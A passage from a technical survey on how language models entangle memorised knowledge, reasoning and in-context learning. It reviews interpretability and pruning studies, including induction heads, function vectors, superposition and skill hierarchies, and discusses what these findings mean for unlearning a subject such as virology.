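Recall also plays a part in reasoning that a model writes out step by step. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a larger OLMo 2 model's wrong tokens in such reasoning. They scored how closely the model's preferences among its 20 most likely next tokens matched how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training data. They calculated similar scores for associations with words further back in the answer and with words in the question.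 For wrong tokens in school maths problems, the immediately preceding words had the highest of the three scores 67% of the time. In one case the model miscounted the fruit in a list, apparently because "appearing 5" is a common phrase.

One of the three scores always has to be the highest, so the 67% doesn't prove that memorisation caused the errors. Comparing correct and incorrect steps is more informative. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on unusual versions of those problems. Removing recall might therefore make a model somewhat less accurate on familiar problems but prevent some mistakes on unusual ones.

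### One direction for recall and reasoning

The curvature edit deletes parts of the weights. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead studied a model's activations as it processes a question. They argue that a single direction in the residual stream controls how much the model reasons and how much it recalls.

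They gave four models with seven to nine billion weights two groups of questions. One group mostly required reasoning, such as calculating (5 + 2) × 3, and the other mostly required memory, such as naming the US capital. For each question, they recorded the stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = average stream for reasoning questions − average stream for memory questions

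A question's position along r showed which group it came from, across several subjects and in both English and Chinese. The position also tended to vary with how much the question relied on reasoning rather than memory. GPT-4o rated MMLU-Pro questions from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and the rank correlation between its ratings and the positions was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which require both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

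To test whether the direction affects the answers, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of it to the stream while the model was working:

h_new = h + α r

A positive α pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative α towards recall. The researchers used positive values for reasoning questions and negative values for memory questions, and most scores rose. For example, Llama 3 8B went from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K. They tuned α beforehand and chose its sign by question type, so these gains depend on someone first identifying which questions need reasoning.

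A negative α made the models worse at school maths problems with altered numbers than at the original problems, which suggests that they partly remember the originals. Another test is less convincing. It used 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and that lay on the "wrong" side of the direction. Pushing the model to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%, but accuracy could not have fallen below 0, and random guessing among ten options would get about 10%.

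Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether a direction of this kind survives further training. Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and 400 questions, half of them maths problems and half factual, with similar ranges of length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly. Nabi then examined a public version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. A newly calculated direction in this version classified 99.5% correctly, but the old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, equivalent to an angle of about 63 degrees. The distinction survived the training but its direction changed, so a developer who wanted to monitor or control it would have to find the direction again.

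Nabi also found that a simple classifier using only the words in each question got 96% right, so the direction could partly reflect differences in vocabulary between maths problems and trivia questions. Hong and colleagues' interventions are some evidence that vocabulary is not the whole explanation, but Nabi did not test whether changing the direction in Qwen changes its answers.

Hong and colleagues count maths as reasoning, but the curvature edit damaged maths more than recall of facts. Both findings can be right, because the direction reflects the model's state before it writes anything, when it has to settle on an approach, while the edit mainly damaged later calculations. In the sheep problem, the edited model chose the right approach but got the calculation wrong.

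Even if the direction controls the balance between recall and reasoning, it doesn't show where the facts are stored. Pushing a model towards reasoning leaves its knowledge of virology in the weights.

### Memories built on reasoning

Memorised answers can also depend on the same calculations as reasoning. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on problems with clear rules, but made about 5% of the training answers wrong. To fit all the data, a model had to learn the rule and memorise the wrong answers.

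One of the tasks was adding four-digit numbers. Early in training, the model gave correct answers even to sums it had seen only with wrong answers. Later it began to produce the memorised errors. Du and colleagues then decoded the residual stream at different layers of the trained model to see whether it still worked out the true sum. At layer 2, they could read off the correct first digit for about 50% of the memorised errors and the memorised wrong digit for only about 10%. By layer 3, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The model seems to have done the addition first and then overwritten the result.

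The other task had questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, the model has to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. If it has memorised a wrong answer to the whole question, it doesn't need to identify Drew. Yet when Du and colleagues erased information about such intermediate people from the stream, the memorised wrong answers also became less likely, though the effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions.

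In these models, then, damaging reasoning also damages memories, but memories can be damaged without harming reasoning. The addition model had learned to answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028 (the correct answer is 7564), and as it learned this error, one neuron's activation on the sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored feed-forward activations from before the model had memorised the errors, memorisation dropped sharply and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

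Merullo and colleagues got a similar result with an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its training images. Their edit cut how often it gave the memorised wrong label for these images from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised how often it gave the correct label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images also improved.

In both experiments, the errors contradict a rule the model can apply, so it can work out the right answer once they are removed. Most of the facts in a virology textbook don't follow from a rule, so the model couldn't work them out after they were removed. The experiments also don't show how a developer could restore earlier activations in a large model that has learned facts and skills together.

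Models trained on large amounts of ordinary text may not learn in the same order either. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked memorised passages in Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. By step 10,000, the one-billion-parameter model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would later recite. Its score on a grammar test first levelled off around the same time, so it memorised passages while it was still learning basic grammar.

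Eichin and colleagues disrupted the final model's recitation by intervening on a small set of weights, mostly in the lower layers. Merullo and colleagues got their best results in much higher layers of a different model. These findings don't give developers a standard place to look for memorised knowledge.

### Learning procedures from documents

The training data offers another way to compare recall with reasoning. If a model answers a maths problem by recalling a worked solution, documents containing that solution should have strongly influenced its answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The test used 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems for each model, and five million documents from the training data.

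Retraining a model without each document in turn would be impossibly expensive. The researchers therefore estimated how the answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

influence of document x = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, L(x) is the loss on the document, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and H is the curvature. They approximated H with a variant of K-FAC. A positive influence means the document makes the answer more likely.

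For the smaller model, the answers to 55% of the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents, compared with 7.4% for the maths problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Some of the maths answers appeared elsewhere in the five million documents, but those documents had little influence.

The influential documents for maths often explained a method. For all 20 problems about the slope of a line, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or equations for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents and apply them to new cases.

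Their sample was a small part of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents with the exact solutions. They think this is unlikely for problems as simple as multiplying small numbers. The estimates also cover only feed-forward weights, and the problems come from three narrow types of maths.

This result can be consistent with the damage that the curvature edit did to arithmetic, because a model can learn a general procedure for addition and still carry it out with weights that it rarely uses for anything else. The influence scores concern where the ability came from, while curvature concerns how widely the model uses the weights behind it.

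The findings also make knowledge and reasoning harder to distinguish. Documents that helped with slopes mostly didn't help with other types of problem, so the models learned a collection of specific methods, stored in the weights like facts. Expert virology includes methods as well as facts, so an edit that removed only facts might leave a model able to plan an experiment, just as the edited OLMo model could still set out the sheep problem.

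Models can even learn a method from a description, without examples. In a follow-up, *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis (2025), trained models on instructions such as a program's source code. The models could then carry out the instructions, though less reliably than when the instructions were in the prompt.

Some researchers have tried teaching models procedures before facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains models first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms and then on ordinary language, code or maths, aiming to reduce the entanglement between knowledge and reasoning. The first stage improved the later training. An earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that different kinds of procedural data improved different algorithmic skills, so even training without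 facts did not produce a single general reasoning ability.

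## Where does in-context learning sit, and does it need stored knowledge?

A model whose virology knowledge has been removed is only useful for general reasoning if it can still use the information in a prompt. Researchers have traced much of this ability to a small share of a model's attention heads. Some of these heads copy text from earlier in the prompt, and others carry a summary of the task shown by the prompt's examples. But examples often just cue something the model already knows, and in those cases removing the knowledge would also remove the in-context learning.

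### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that in-context learning depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head predicts B.

Take the text "Orla Venn opened the letter. Nobody had warned Orla", and suppose each name is one token. A model that has never seen this name can still predict "Venn", using two heads in different layers:

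1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Venn" attends to the token just before it. The vector at "Venn" now carries the information that "Orla" came before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Orla" gives most of its attention to positions that carry a record of "Orla", and so attends to "Venn".
3. The induction head copies "Venn" into the stream at the second "Orla", which makes "Venn" more likely as the next token.

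Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head scores high if, at each token in the second copy, it attends to the token that followed that same token in the first copy. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01.

Induction heads matter a great deal for repeating things in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recalled items from a list in its prompt, and after recalling one item, it recalled the next one on the list with a probability of 0.98. Switching off 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, compared with 0.90 for 50 random heads.

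In-context copying depends on feed-forward layers as well as attention. *Reading Without a Reader* found that switching off the feed-forward layer beside the top induction head harmed copying at least as much as switching off the head. A whole feed-forward layer is much larger than one head, so this doesn't settle which matters more.

Some copying also works on meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words and help models with tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers switched off the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it exactly. A model can only paraphrase a word if it has stored the word's meaning, so this route depends on knowledge from training.

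### Function vectors

A model can't complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" by copying, because the answer, Cairo, isn't in it. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) found that certain attention heads carry a compact representation of the task as a whole, which became known as a function vector.

To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing and the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If the correct answer becomes much more likely, the head carries information about the task. The function vector for a task is the sum of these average outputs, ā, over the k heads with the highest scores:

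v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In nearly all of them, adding the function vector to the residual stream while the model processed shuffled examples restored most of its accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads this way lowered accuracy far more than removing induction heads. The top 2% of heads of each kind hardly overlapped, but many heads scored fairly high on both measures. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads.

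Earlier studies attributed more in-context learning to induction heads, partly because they measured it differently, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Copying improves a model's score on this measure, and ordinary text offers many chances to copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could predict 32% of tokens in the analysed training data by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the text.

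Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in training. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, and many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Şahin and colleagues tested whether the later ability needs the earlier one by training a one-billion-weight model whose loss left out every token it could predict by copying. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, yet on 34 tasks that don't require copying it scored 19.5%, compared with the ordinary model's 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the right answer often appears among the examples. When the researchers excluded such examples, the model with weaker copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The model with weaker copying still had some induction heads,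 so the experiment doesn't show that a model could do without them entirely.

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how the model is built. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on an ordinary three-billion-weight transformer and two variants that reuse layers. One variant started shallow and grew during training by duplicating its layers, and the other ran the same block of layers twice. In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples, but the variants relied on induction heads more than the ordinary model did.

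### Recognising a task and learning a new one

The capitals prompt doesn't teach a model that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. It only shows which stored fact to retrieve. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition, and they call picking up a mapping that was not in the training data task learning. They separated the two by changing the labels in the examples:

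| Labels | Example for a film review | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "I loved it": positive | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "I loved it": positive or negative, by chance | Recognition only |
| Arbitrary | "I loved it": 1 | Learning only |

The experiments covered GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, and larger models did hardly any better. With arbitrary labels, large models improved steadily as the number of examples grew, while small models improved little. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones.

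So task learning appears to need a larger model than task recognition does. But it may still draw on stored concepts, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that learns to answer "1" for good reviews has learned a new name for a category it already had.

Flipped labels are a harder test, because the examples contradict the labels' usual meanings. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave models with 1 to 12 billion weights examples in which "negative" marked the good reviews and "positive" the bad ones. With eight correctly labelled examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly. With eight flipped examples, it followed the flipped rule 52.6% of the time and gave the true label 47.4% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The flipped examples had weakened the labels' usual meanings without replacing them. Krishna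 Kumar's main measure, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

Other results suggest that this limit is not fixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models could learn flipped labels in tasks such as classifying hate speech, and Krishna Kumar cites work by Wei and colleagues in which models the size of GPT-3 eventually adopted them. Changing the weights through fine-tuning also helps. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did very badly on a task of judging whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped, and fine-tuning did much better.

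Recognition and learning also seem to use different heads. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored each head by what its output, a, does to the candidate labels. Every token has a vector w, and the model favours a token more strongly the further the stream points along its vector. The scores are

recognition = length of P a

learning = average of a · (w_correct − w_wrong) ÷ length of P a

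Here P keeps only the part of the output that lies in the space of the label vectors, and the average covers all the wrong labels. Suppose "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is correct. A head with output (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of about 4.2 and a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head with output (1, 0, 5) scores 1 on both measures, because it promotes the correct label slightly and the wrong one not at all.

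On seven datasets, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads cut that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. So the model mostly still gave valid labels, but it chose the wrong one more often. Induction heads overlapped mainly with recognition heads.

A head could get a high learning score by using the model's stored knowledge of which words are positive, without learning anything from the examples, so Yang, Cho and Inoue replaced the labels with arbitrary ones. Removing the learning heads still did about as much harm as before, but removing the recognition heads did much less.

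### Invented and unfamiliar languages

A model has less stored knowledge to fall back on when it translates a language absent from its training data. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 constructed languages. Some, such as Klingon, have invented vocabularies, while others, such as Interlingua, borrow their words from natural languages. The study scored translations into English from 0 to 100 by how many letter sequences and words matched a reference translation. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 9.8 points for languages with invented words and by 5.1 points for the others. The model could use words from the prompt, and it gained more from them when it had less relevant vocabulary of its own. But its training data probably included some text in these languages.

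*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) split a grammar book for Kalamang, a recently documented natural language, into translated example sentences and explanations of the grammar. Adding the explanations to the examples changed scores by less than a point, while removing the examples lowered them by up to 8 points. The models learned from the examples but made almost no use of the explanations.

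Kapl and colleagues used artificial languages in which a small set of rules determines which symbols can come next. They trained small models on many such languages and tested them on new ones, where no stored fact could help. Variants that reuse layers predicted the new languages better than an ordinary transformer, but only after about 15 symbols. These models must have stored a general method for working out rules, but they had to infer each new language's rules from the prompt.

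Picking up a structure from a prompt is also easier than reasoning with it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models could often infer the layout of an invented space but failed at a further task that depended on it. Frontier reasoning models did much better than open-weights models but did not fully solve the task.

### Why in-context learning can appear and then fade

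During training, a model can often predict a token either from the context or from an association stored in its weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied how these strategies compete in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Each training sequence contained two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a third for the model to label. One of the first two was always the same kind of character as the third, and each kind kept its label throughout training, so the model could either look up the label in the sequence or memorise it.

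Earlier work by Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning is more likely to develop when related items cluster together in the training data, when there are many classes, and when the examples of each class vary. Natural language has such clusters, since a name that appears once in a document often appears again. If labels change from one sequence to the next, memorising them doesn't help, so the model has to learn them from the context.

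In Singh and colleagues' model, in-context learning appeared early, but a different strategy began to replace it after several million training sequences and was dominant by about 20 million. This hybrid strategy needed the correct label to be somewhere in the sequence, but used associations from training to choose which label to copy. When the researchers attached the correct label to the wrong character, the trained model still picked that label 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

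Both strategies used the model's second layer to find a label in the sequence and copy it to the output, but they used the first layer differently. During the in-context phase, first-layer heads gave each label information about the character before it, as in an induction circuit. Later, the same heads attended to the label itself, and the second layer matched it to the new character using what the model had learned in training. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier snapshots of the model, behaviour barely changed in the snapshots taken after the initial circuit had formed.

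Sharing also helped in-context learning to develop. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new model made slow progress. With the second layer from a model that had ended up with the hybrid strategy, it learned quickly. The researchers capture both effects in a simplified model of the loss:

loss = (E_context + μ) × E_weights + α × C

E_context and E_weights are the errors of the two strategies, which share some parameters. C is large when both strategies are active, and α sets how strongly they compete. Because the errors multiply, reducing either one lowers the loss. If μ is above zero, in-context learning always leaves some loss that the stored associations can remove, so in-context learning eventually fades during training. If μ is zero, the strategy that forms first can last.

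This suggested that making in-context learning as accurate as the alternative would make it last. In-context learning did persist when the matching example was the identical image rather than another drawing of the same character. The change also worked in a 12-layer transformer.

Architecture can also affect the balance between in-context learning and memorisation. In a similar task, Kapl and colleagues found that 12-layer models that reuse layers kept more in-context learning but memorised fewer labels than an ordinary 12-layer model.

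Large language models don't seem to lose in-context learning in the same way. Yin and Steinhardt found that the Pythia models' accuracy at learning from examples kept rising until the end of training. The finding of shared circuitry probably matters more for removal, since an edit aimed at stored associations could damage attention heads that in-context learning also uses.

### Removing facts while keeping in-context learning

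The best evidence that in-context learning can survive a loss of facts comes from pruning. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, removed growing shares of the weights from OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. Their method chose weights whose removal changed each layer's output as little as possible, without targeting any subject. They then recorded how much they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value:

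| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Answering with the evidence in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Answering from a prompt that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a numerical rule from examples | 60% |

The curvature edit described earlier similarly harmed answers from memory more than answers from a supplied text. This could happen even if facts and in-context learning share the same weights, because recalling thousands of separate facts may take more capacity than finding an answer in a prompt. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared large models with smaller ones trained separately, which fits this explanation.

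*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the opposite case by removing heads that read the information in a logic problem. Removing three small groups of these heads together reduced deduction to nearly zero. Removing any one group barely affected the general knowledge scores of Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 but lowered those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B more. The other groups can compensate when one is missing, so the single-group results are weak evidence that stored knowledge would survive the loss of all three.

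In-context learning can depend closely on stored concepts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) translated the outputs of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into words. Some heads produced a description of the task, such as "cities" for a question about capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. Others produced the answer, such as "Tokyo". On average, 73% of the heads that described a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a set of examples. Strengthening the outputs of these heads corrected some wrong answers, which suggests that they help the model retrieve the right fact. They could not do so if an edit had removed that fact.

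This dependence partly helps a developer who is removing virology, because a few example questions could no longer draw out the missing knowledge, although a user could still supply the facts in the prompt. But the removal could also damage concepts that virology shares with other subjects. If it damaged the model's concept of a protein, the model might struggle to learn any new rule that involves proteins, including one in a prompt about nutrition. Tests that use familiar tasks with their usual labels could miss this damage, since a model can often do those tasks by recognition alone. Tests after a removal should therefore include arbitrary labels and invented rules, preferably in subjects close to the one removed.

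## Why do capabilities become entangled during pre-training?

Capabilities become entangled for at least four reasons. A model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, it builds advanced skills out of simpler ones, its training doesn't reward it for keeping skills apart, and the subjects overlap. A different way of training might reduce some of this entanglement, but it can't remove the overlap between subjects such as virology and immunology.

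### More features than dimensions

A language model often represents a feature, meaning a property such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its vectors. A vector of 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model can probably use many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

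In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. If features are rare, few are active at once, and the network can filter out most of the interference. Expert knowledge of viruses is rare in ordinary text, so we might expect a model to store much of it in overlapping features.

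To see what overlap does to a removal, take three features in a plane, each with a direction of length 1 and an angle of 120° between any two:

w₁ = (1, 0)  w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A developer who wants to delete the first feature removes whatever lies along w₁ from every vector, which here means setting the first number to zero. The second feature's direction becomes (0, 0.87) and the third's becomes (0, −0.87). In general,

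squared length left = 1 − cos²(angle between the two directions)

The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so each of the other two features keeps 75% of its squared length. The two remain distinguishable, but both signals are weaker than the ones later layers were trained to use.

A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describes a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

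Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

In the triangle this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so three features share two dimensions equally.

Any two directions in a large model usually overlap much less than this. If their cosine is 0.1, deleting one removes only 1% of the other's squared length. But removing a subject may mean deleting many directions, and the losses add up. Deleting 400 of 4,000 dimensions would remove, on average, 10% of a random direction's squared length. Related features could lose more. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference, while those that often occur together may end up partly aligned. Virology and immunology often appear in the same texts, so their features may be partly aligned.

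Networks can also share neurons when they calculate something new. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a simple function to each of many inputs. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions, so deleting one neuron would affect all of them. The network shared neurons this way only when the loss punished large errors especially heavily. With an ordinary squared-error loss, it handled half of the inputs well and ignored the rest.

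It is harder to tell how much superposition explains in real language models. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from their toy networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that language models rely heavily on superposition. In its toy model, strong superposition makes the loss fall roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width, an exponent of 1. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 for open language models, which is close. But that analysis treats every token as a feature and examines only the final step, where the model turns its vector into token probabilities.

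Neurons can also respond to several unrelated concepts even when the network has room to give each concept its own neuron, because the random starting weights linked those concepts to the same neuron. If lack of room were the only cause, a wide enough model would separate its features on its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

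### Skills built on other skills

Two skills can also share components because one is part of the other. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied this with parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit was assigned a different set of four task bits. If only one control bit was on, the network had to output the parity of its four task bits. If all four were on, it had to output the parity of all 16 bits in the four sets.

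Suppose the four sets contain 1011, 0110, 1000 and 1111. Their parities are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the parity of those four answers is 0. The 16 bits together contain ten ones, so their parity is also 0. A network that can do the four small tasks therefore needs only one more easy step to find the parity of all 16 bits, which is to take the parity of its four answers.

The researchers trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on an equal mixture of the five tasks. Within 2 billion samples, 27 of them learned the 16-bit task, most within 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the 16-bit task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples, even though that gave them five times as many samples of the task as the networks trained on the mixture.

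Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the small parities in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second. In line with this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the 16-bit task from the mixture, and they learned it more slowly. Widening the single layer to match the deeper networks' number of weights didn't help, as only 16 of 40 succeeded.

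Parity is an extreme case because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 bits does no better than guessing, so training provides almost no signal for partial progress. In most real subjects, partial knowledge helps. A model that knows a little about proteins will predict a text about viruses a little better. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks have similarly strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text.

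Skills don't have to depend on one another. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) used a similar parity problem without the composite task. Networks learned each skill separately, at a time that depended on how common the skill was in the data. A simple formula fitted to the first skill predicted when a network would learn the other four. Leaving one skill out of data like this shouldn't stop a network from learning the rest.

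Language probably falls somewhere between these two cases. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge during pre-training in a consistent order across models, and that this order reflects which skills are made up of others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "domino effect" in which some skills start to develop just after others are complete. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), small transformers had to learn two rules for continuing a sequence while 10% of the input was hidden. Models trained on everything at once did not generalise to both rules within 1,200 passes through the data, but models that started with easier versions did.

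If a model learns one skill before another, that is only weak evidence that the second depends on the first, since the first may just be simpler. There is also little theory on whether such dependence exists. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes that earlier proofs that learning easy tasks helps with hard ones in pre-training required specially designed data, architectures or training procedures.

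If skills do form a hierarchy, the effect of removing one depends on its level. Deleting one of the small parities would break the 16-bit task, but deleting only the final step would leave all four small parities intact. Expert virology is presumably near the top of such a hierarchy and depends on general biology and chemistry. Dependence between skills is therefore a smaller obstacle to removing virology from a general model than to training a model on virology alone.

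### Nothing rewards separation

The training loss depends only on a model's predictions, so two networks that make the same predictions get the same loss, whether their circuits are separate or mixed.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks that used different bits and so had no need to share neurons. Each family had three small tasks and a composite. They ranked the neurons by how much the first composite task depended on them, then pruned the least important ones for as long as a short round of further training could still bring that task back to 98% accuracy. At that point, further training could often partly restore the second composite task too, because its circuit had survived in neurons that the first task needed.

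The result varied a great deal with the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights. The same procedure permanently removed the second task in some networks, but in others the two tasks remained entangled. The data and the tasks were the same each time, so at least some of the entanglement was due to chance during training.

To separate the tasks deliberately, the researchers trained the networks further on the first composite task with an extra penalty called a group lasso:

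R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

total = loss + λR(θ)

Each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, θᵢ is a single weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, two neurons whose weight vectors have lengths 3 and 4 give a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. Lengths of 5 and 0 give a penalty of only 5, although the sum of the squared weights is 25 in both cases. The penalty therefore favours using a few neurons for the task and setting the weights of the others to zero.

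After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the networks much further without losing the first task, and they could no longer recover the second task at any level of pruning. But the extra training used only data from the first task, so it pushed the networks to lose everything else. A developer who wants to remove only virology would have to train on examples of everything the model should still be able to do.

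Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested more directly whether entanglement makes removal harmful, in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models with 254 million weights on the same English Wikipedia text. For a different share of the training steps in each model, from none to all, they controlled which weights the biology articles could change. The larger this share, the further apart the model's internal representations of biology and other subjects were. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model, none of which used information about how the model had been trained.

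Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the unlearning methods, the damage to other subjects was about four times smaller in the least entangled models than in the ordinary one. With the third, it was about 1.3 times smaller, a difference within the margin of error. They acknowledge that the special training could also have changed other properties of the models. Still, the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that how a model is organised affects how much removing one subject damages others.

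### Random and targeted pruning

Michaud and colleagues also tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary language model, into a smaller specialist in Python. They estimated how much deleting each component would change the loss on Python code, and pruned those with the smallest estimated effect. For comparison, they pruned components at random. They then trained both versions further on Python.

Targeted pruning did better than random pruning at first, but the gap closed with further training. In one comparison, the researchers removed half of the feed-forward neurons and 20% of the dimensions of the residual stream. After 5,365 steps of further training, the targeted version had regained the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the random version was at 1.301. They concluded that the model doesn't seem to have separate sets of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their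 method could find.

Their method may have missed some. The estimated effects of deleting neurons had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effects (on a logarithmic scale), but for dimensions of the residual stream the correlation was only 0.05, so the targeted choice of those dimensions was close to random. They also tested the pruned models only on Python, so we don't know whether targeted pruning removed more of the other skills.

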